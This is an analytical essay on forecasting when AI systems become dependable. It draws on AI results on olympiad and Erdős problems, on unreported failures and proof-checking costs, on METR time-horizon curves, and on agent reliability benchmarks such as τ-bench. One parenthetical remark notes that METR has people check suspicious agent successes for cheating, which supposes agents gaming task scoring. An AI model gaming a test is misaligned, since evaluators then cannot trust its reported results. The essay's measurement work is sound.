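The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of them, enough for a silver medal, after people translated the problems into a formal language by hand. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that one solution took minutes and others up to three days. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems* (2024), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped score the solutions, wrote that students would also have done better with that much time, but that the times would probably come down.

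Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. The model worked from the official problem statements and within the students' time limit, which DeepMind's systems had not done a year earlier. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score, though former medallists graded it rather than the contest's officials.

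It therefore took one year to go from a slow, assisted demonstration to an unaided one under contest conditions. Solving five problems out of six is still weak evidence of dependability. With a uniform prior, the central 90% interval for the success rate runs from 48% to 95%. Contest problems are also known to be solvable by a good student in a few hours, while an open problem may be beyond every existing method.

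### Research results in 2026

The first open problems that AI solved were minor. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of them. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that mathematicians generally consider these relatively easy, and that one had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test.

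More important results followed quickly. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. In September OpenAI's agents proved that the speed of a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can grow without bound in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it.

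On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge had found it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof.

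A correct proof is correct no matter how many attempts failed before it. But a mathematician deciding whether to give a model a new problem needs to know how often such attempts succeed, which can't be calculated from a list of successes alone.

### The unreported failures

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He also pointed out that outsiders often do not know what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians guided them, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

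OpenAI's announcement of 1 August, for example, presented results on ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried to solve without success. If it had also spent $200 on each of 90 unsolved problems, the average cost per solution would be $2,000.

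OpenAI disclosed more about its work on Navier–Stokes. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids, it moved the others to Navier–Stokes. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, so counting the unsuccessful work more than doubles the token count.

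In October OpenAI released 722 papers containing 372 results and disclosed that its model had tried about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). The number of results was therefore about 9% of the number of problems tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%. The rate is about 6% if only those described as full solutions are counted, and about 4% if only those with a complete computer-checked proof are counted.

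The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. If each failed problem used as much computing as each successful one, the cost per result, including failures, was between $1,100 and $11,000.

Nobody knows the corresponding success rate for human mathematicians, because they rarely publish their failures either. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who was impressed by the unit-distance result, said he had once tried and failed to disprove the same conjecture.

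### Tests with a known denominator

Several groups have reported results on a whole set of problems instead of only the successes. The table adds OpenAI's October release for comparison.

| Test | Date | Problems or statements | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's study of Erdős problems listed as open | February 2026 | 700 | 4 or 5 new solutions |
| Search for Lean proofs of Erdős statements | By September 2026 | 353 | 9 |
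| First Proof, first round | February 2026 | 10 | About 5 by OpenAI, 6 by Google |
| First Proof, second round | By September 2026 | 10 | 7 by at least one of four systems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 68 | 2 by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models |
| OpenAI's release | October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 results, about 234 of them full solutions |

In Google's study, the researchers counted 13 of the 700 problems as addressed, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that eight of these were existing solutions found in the literature. The other five were apparently new, though Liu counts four. Some of the 700 were not really open, so 13 in 700 is not a success rate for proving things.

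The First Proof project avoids this problem. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, which they had already proved but not published. No model could therefore have seen the proofs. Every lemma did have a fairly short proof, which probably explains much of the gap between 50% or more on these lemmas and 3% on the hardest Erdős problems. OpenAI's staff also helped the model in the first round by interacting with it by hand. In the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves.

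FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to what a forecaster needs. Bloom chose 68 open problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone and without internet access, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, which gives a central 90% interval of about 1% to 9% for its success rate on problems like these, again with a uniform prior.

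The benchmark may understate the models' mathematical ability, because they had to formalise their arguments as well as find them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. The unit-distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

### When a rare success repeats

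How well a first success predicts dependable performance depends on how much the model's success rate varies from problem to problem. Adamczewski and Bloom collected evidence on this by giving GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets.

| Erdős problem | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 548 | 1 | 3 |
| 571 | 1 | 3 |
| 56 others | 0 | 172 |

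If Astra's success rate had been 3% on every problem, its chance of solving a given problem in all four attempts would have been less than one in a million. In the first run, Astra solved problems 74 and 126, and also problem 1, which did not count towards the score because it cost $405. It succeeded in 9 of its 11 other attempts at these three problems, so the first run was a good guide to how reliably it could solve them.

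The results on the 56 unsolved problems are harder to interpret because Astra tried each problem only two to five times. Even five failures are compatible with a success rate of 45% on a particular problem. Together, the 172 failures would put the success rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence, but only if it were the same for every problem.

Epoch AI had studied repetition on a larger scale a year earlier. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of 290 FrontierMath problems. Unlike the Erdős problems, these have known answers, which Epoch AI keeps private and which are very hard to guess.

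| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

The first two rows let us estimate how well one success predicts another. If each run solves 85 problems and two runs together solve 101, then both runs solve 85 + 85 − 101 = 69 of the same problems. GPT-5 therefore had an 81% chance (69 out of 85) of solving a problem it had solved in the previous run, and an 8% chance (16 out of 205) of solving one it had missed. A smaller experiment on 48 harder problems gave a similar result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs and eight in total, so it solved four of the first run's six again in the second.

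The 81% mostly reflects problems that GPT-5 solved nearly every time. For a problem it solved only once in 32 runs, the rule of succession gives a success rate of about 6%. Most of the problems first solved in the later runs were presumably of this kind, but doubling the number of runs from 16 to 32 added only four problems. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and every attempt failed.

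Forecasters need to know whether a later model will reliably solve the problems that today's models solve occasionally. Epoch AI thought this likely, because if a model sometimes finds the right idea, the idea is within reach. Different models tended to solve the same problems. Together, the runs in Epoch AI's collection, by various models, had solved 165 problems (57%), including 140 that were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved.

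This agreement suggests that rare successes are not flukes, but it comes from a single generation of models and cannot show what happened in the next. Epoch AI proposed checking how many future gains came from the 165 problems and how many from problems that no model had solved. A model that scores 70% must have solved at least 38 of the previously unsolved problems. The total score doesn't show which group the other gains came from, so a forecaster needs results for each problem.

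FrontierMath Erdős suggests that some capabilities may become dependable without a visible period of rare success first. The four models that scored zero failed all eight of their combined attempts at problems 74 and 126. Astra then solved both problems every time. Eight failures cannot rule out a success rate of up to 31%, so the earlier models may have been closer to solving them than they looked. Still, a forecaster who waited for GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed once before predicting dependable success would have had no warning.

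### What a cheap check is worth

Suppose an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. The average cost of a correct proof is then c/p, plus the cost of checking. At $100 an attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $10,000 before checking. There is a 37% chance that the first hundred attempts all fail, but 459 attempts, costing about $46,000, would give a 99% chance of at least one success.

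A buyer who sees only checked proofs can therefore treat a system that succeeds on 1% of attempts as one that succeeds 99% of the time but sometimes costs $46,000. In the wait formula, the success rate required of a single attempt drops from 99% to 1%, shortening the distance by two nines. The pass@k arithmetic applies again, but here it benefits the user.

Adamczewski and Bloom make the same calculation for their benchmark. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000, which they say may be modest for an important open problem. But that is the cost of solving any one of the problems on the list, and a mathematician usually cares about a particular one. Running the benchmark again would probably produce new proofs for problems 74 and 126, and might produce nothing else. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five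 problems solved.

The calculation fails for problems the model has no chance of solving, and a buyer can't tell in advance which those are. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can never solve a problem and a 50% chance that it succeeds on 1% of attempts. After 300 failures, the probability that the model can solve it drops to about 5%. Another $100 attempt then has roughly a 1 in 2,100 chance of producing a proof, so the cost per expected success has risen from $20,000 initially to more than $210,000. At some point it makes more sense to wait for a better model.

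Some problems have no solution that the test would accept. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, another Epoch AI benchmark, consists of 50 unsolved problems whose answers are objects, such as graphs or polynomials, that a program can test. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable, because the object they ask for may not exist. Lean avoids part of this difficulty by letting a model prove that a conjecture is false, but the usual axioms of mathematics may be too weak to prove or disprove it.

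### When the check is weak or missing

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. In the search over 353 Erdős statements, a solution to problem 741 depended on which definition of "density" Erdős had in mind. The agent disproved one reading and proved another, and a third remains open. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies a lot. The formal statement of one major result about the Riemann zeta function was nine lines long and used Mathlib's standard definition, which leaves little room for error.

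Proofs in ordinary language are more troublesome, because a checker that is usually right may still not be good enough. Suppose it accepts every correct proof and a fraction e of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

p / [p + (1 − p)e]

The less often a system produces a correct proof, the more accurate the checker has to be for accepted proofs to be reliable. If 1% of a system's proofs are correct and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones, only 17% of the accepted proofs are correct. To raise that to 91%, the checker would have to accept no more than about one bad proof in a thousand. A system that succeeds half the time would reach 95% with the checker that accepts 5% of bad proofs.

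Current checkers of ordinary-language proofs make mistakes. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the company first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, then changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent from Liu's own group, found mistakes that OpenAI's model had missed in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Not every mistake ruins a proof. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised fourteen.

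Human referees are better at this, but they are slow and expensive. The second round of First Proof needed a pool of thirty experts to grade 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system. If an expert's time cost $1,000 per proof, checking every attempt by a system with a 1% success rate would add $100,000 to the average cost of a correct proof. At that price, raising the success rate would be worth far more than making the attempts cheaper.

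## Software agents on timed tasks: reading the delay from a success curve

An agent has to succeed on nearly every attempt when nobody can check its work as easily as a computer checks a proof. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as software tasks get longer, and how quickly the length of tasks that new models can complete is growing. A forecaster can combine the two measurements to estimate how long it will take agents to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time.

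### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes on half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

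METR timed the tasks by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or a researcher's estimate where there was no usable time. The professionals were new to the code they worked on, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours. When METR timed changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

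Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every run as a success or a failure. (METR now starts six runs per task and has people check suspicious successes for cheating.) Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

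T_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so T_50 is h. At 80% it equals ¼, so the 50% and 80% horizons determine the slope. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.81.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts this to 0.87, the slope to use in the formula above. Using 0.6 directly would make the 99% horizon about ten times too short.

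### How fast horizons grow

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

That estimate is now out of date. The doubling time estimated from 2024 models alone was already 143 days. Early in 2026, the commentary *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

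The trend had not slowed by November 2026. METR published new measurements that month in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from a report by The Information: GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

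Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, Astra would have an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours if its 50% horizon is 40 hours. The gap may have widened since. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a tenfold difference.

Forecasters who relied on the older trend were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours, or one working week. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the January forecast much too conservative.

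### From a horizon to a delay

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every D months and the success curve keeps its shape, so that T_p is always the same fraction of T_50. Agents succeed half the time on tasks of length t when T_50 reaches t. They succeed with probability p when T_p reaches t, and by then T_50 has grown to t × (T_50/T_p). The time between the two dates is therefore

delay = D × log₂(T_50/T_p)

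Task length cancels out, so if the assumptions hold, the delay is the same for a ten-minute task as for a ten-hour one.

The ratio T_50/T_p depends on the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

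p = 0.5^(t/T_50), so T_50/T_p = ln 0.5 / ln p

For 99% success the ratio is 0.693/0.01005, or 69. A *Weibull* curve adds a parameter k that lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

p = 0.5^[(t/T_50)^k], so T_50/T_p = (ln 0.5 / ln p)^(1/k)

When k = 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. When k is below 1, the failure rate is highest at the start and then falls. At k = 0.6, the ratio is 69^(1/0.6), or about 1,160. The logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives a ratio of 99^(1/0.81), or about 280 using the unrounded slope.

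| Curve | T_50/T_99 | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 69 | 35 minutes | 22 months | 43 months |
| Logistic through GPT-5's horizons | 280 | 9 minutes | 29 months | 57 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1,160 | 2 minutes | 37 months | 71 months |

An agent that succeeds on half of week-long tasks may therefore be 99% dependable only on tasks of a few minutes. But with exponential growth, the horizon increases a thousandfold in about ten doublings, so although the three curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 17, their dates for dependable performance differ by only 15 months.

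The doubling time matters more, because raising it from 3.6 months to seven nearly doubles every delay. The pace could also change partway. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, the 29 months in the middle row would become 46.

The same arithmetic gives the time needed for each further nine of reliability at high success rates:

T = D × log₂(10) / k

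The logistic curve uses β in place of k. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting the chance of failure tenfold, takes 12 months with a constant failure rate, 15 months on the logistic curve and 20 months on the Weibull curve. Waymo's early test reports implied 3.6 years per nine.

These delays are counted from the point when agents succeed half the time, which may be well after the first demonstration. A company that can make many attempts could publish a success when its agent works 5% of the time. On the logistic curve, going from 5% to 50% takes 19 months, so the delay from demonstration to 99% reliability would be about four years.

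### Why Ord gave up the constant failure rate

Ord originally argued that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them can ruin the whole task. If each stretch of work carries the same risk, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under this assumption, 80% horizons should be 0.32 times as long as 50% horizons. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, 99% success would come about four years after 50% success.

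People did not fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The improved fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, because a curve with an extra parameter nearly always fits better. The agents' values of k clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people, and had changed little as models improved. Progress had come almost entirely from stretching the curve to longer tasks, which supports the assumption that it keeps its shape.

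If k is below 1, agents do better than Ord had expected on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Their 99% horizon is therefore shorter than he had expected, which is bad news for someone who needs 99% success. For GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 21 minutes. METR reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

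Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve. The logistic fitted slightly better, but the two gave similar results except for very short and very long tasks. The Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the data can't show which curve is right. At 3.6 months per doubling, a twentyfold difference is about 16 months of progress. A forecast for the end of the decade can tolerate that much uncertainty, but it makes the estimate useless to a manager deciding today whether to give an agent a two-minute task or a forty-minute one.

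### Harder tasks or safer later steps?

A success curve can flatten out even if agents are no less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard ones, on which the chance of success halves with every ten minutes of length, and half are easy ones, on which it halves with every thousand minutes. The agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but its average success rate is 75% on ten-minute tasks, 52% on 40-minute tasks and 50% on 50-minute tasks, as if it rarely failed after the first half hour. The curve flattens because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks, so almost all its successes at those lengths are on easy ones.

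Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from such a mixture. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted Weibull curve had a k of 0.53, lower than the value that changed Ord's mind.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations, because if an agent fails the same tasks every time, the cause is differences between tasks. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to account for these differences and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. For several leading models, the rate seemed to rise.

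That reading assumes the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested the assumption on artificial chains of calculations and found it failed. When the open model gpt-oss-20b had to do 96 steps instead of 48, its success rate on the first 48 fell by more than 30 percentage points. About half of that drop was due to the longer lists in the prompt. Nobody has shown whether a similar effect occurs in METR's longer tasks.

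A buyer who needs an agent for one particular task, which it now completes half the time, could use the constant-rate figure of 22 months, or about 11 months if Zhao's median estimate for leading models is right. A buyer who will give the agent many different tasks of the same length needs the average success rate to reach 99%. The hardest tasks lower that average, so the 29 or 37 months in the table are better estimates. Zhao also cites Jonas Moss, who found that allowing for differences in difficulty changes even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

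### Why METR does not publish 99% horizons

METR gives practical reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The results would also depend more on the choice of method and on any faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%. Kwa and colleagues had already found that they did not have enough data for a 95% horizon.

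METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to 50% and 80% horizons, since the trends for those two are so alike. That would justify using the same doubling time in the conversion, but the evidence for it doesn't extend above 80%.

Success rates may also have a ceiling that longer horizons do not raise. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry tried a logistic curve capped at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With that ceiling and GPT-5's slope, the ratio for 99% success would rise from 280 to about 660 and the delay from 29 to 34 months. If the ceiling were 99% or lower, longer horizons alone would never bring agents to 99% success.

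### How well the curve fits

Barry considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, but also found that a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole curve. A steep logistic curve implies that an agent almost never fails a task lasting seconds. Real agents occasionally do, and the fitting procedure penalises confident wrong predictions so heavily that these failures flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

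Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimated that 80% of individual people's times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about a third and raised its 80% horizon slightly.

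The next table applies the horizon formula to Barry's figures. Its last two columns extrapolate well beyond anything METR measured.

| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied T_50/T_99 | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic fit | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 2,300 | 40 months |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | Just over 2 hours | At most 150 | At most 26 months |
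| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 385 | 31 months |
| One slope shared by all models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 240 | 28 months |

The shared slope is probably the best choice, because it gave the most accurate predictions when Barry tested the fits on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. A single model's results contain too few informative failures to estimate its own slope reliably. The shared slope implies a delay of 28 months, close to the 29 from GPT-5's horizons, so 28 to 29 months is a reasonable central estimate for the logistic curve.

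GPT-5's own slope is less certain than this agreement suggests. Zhao's fit to METR's data puts it at 1.11 instead of 0.81, which cuts the ratio from 280 to 63 and the delay to about 22 months. Part of the difference probably comes from a penalty in METR's original fitting procedure that made every curve too shallow. METR removed the penalty in March 2026.

Long tasks are the scarcest. The suite METR (2026) introduced that January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 13 months of progress at the current pace. A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, several of which Opus 4.6 did unusually well on, cut its horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were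 unreliable. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal describes their human times as estimates, so Astra's horizon of a working week is only a rough figure.

### Is a doubling always the same size?

The conversion treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a *spline*, a curve that can bend to fit the data. The spline predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line.

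The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so the conversion would estimate a year for each at the current pace.

This means the curve's shape changes slightly. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in the flat region, where a small change in its success rate would move the horizon a long way, so the slope drawn through that point is unreliable. The gap between agents reaching 99% on five-minute tasks and reaching it on half-hour tasks may also be shorter than the nine months implied by the current doubling time.

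Outside the flat region, the relationship is close to a straight line, and the old and new methods give almost the same curves for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship may not hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the suite. If difficulty rises more steeply beyond that, horizons could grow more slowly even while the models improve at the same rate.

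### The trend is sturdier than the horizons

Many errors in the horizons barely affect the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. Kwa and colleagues trusted their slope more than any single model's horizon for a similar reason. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the horizons of all the models together.

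*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. It also included the attempts in which people failed, which METR leaves out, and this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

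If all the horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date on which agents reach a 50% success rate on a given task shifts by about four months at the current pace, but the delay from there to 99% does not change. A 10% error in the doubling time changes a 29-month delay by about three months. Both changes are small compared with the 15-month difference between the constant-rate and Weibull curves.

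ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would have finished them faster than the people who timed the easier tasks would have. If so, the longest tasks would be longer than they appear, recent horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months.

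## Software agents in repeated use and real work

A company that uses an agent to answer customers needs it to handle the similar requests it gets each day correctly every time. METR's horizons cannot show whether an agent will do that, because they come from success rates averaged over many tasks. They also come from tasks that METR selected and a program can score. OpenAI's figures for the tasks its own researchers give to agents are much lower, and a forecaster has to decide how much this difference should lengthen the estimated delay.

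### Repeating the same conversation

The benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k to agent testing in 2024. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must handle the request while following the company's written policy. It can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel orders by editing a database. The test compares the final database with what it should contain. The simulated customer words things differently each time, so repeating a task is like having several people call with the same problem. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%.

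Faults in the test made agents look worse than they were. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later check that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the scoring key and ambiguous instructions. An agent that always passed the 26 sound tasks and always failed the faulty ones would have scored 52%, however many times it repeated the test.

### Fifteen models, twelve measures

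Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University kept the 26 sound airline tasks and added 165 from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. In further runs they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail 20% of the time. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their finished work. From the results they calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

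Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and showed almost no gain on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. Most handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Calibration was one of the things that improved. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. That requires *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, which generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Discrimination matters for the delay because an agent that recognises its doubtful cases can pass them to a person. METEO did this with the weather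 bulletins it could not analyse, and was dependable on the rest.

### What outcome consistency measures

The study's measure of *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Suppose four agents each attempt two tasks five times. The last column treats the observed success rates as the true ones.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of five more successes in a row, averaged over the tasks |
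|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% | 0.04 | 4% |
| C | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

A and B differ in the same way as the uneven and uniform systems used earlier to compare pass@k and pass^k, and the measure captures this difference well. However, it also gives the top score to D, which never succeeds. When an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. So low consistency in newer models may partly reflect progress on tasks that older models always failed.

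This could also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. But a smaller model that failed the hard tasks every time would also get a higher consistency score. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure, because it always rises with the success rate, so a buyer should probably prefer it.

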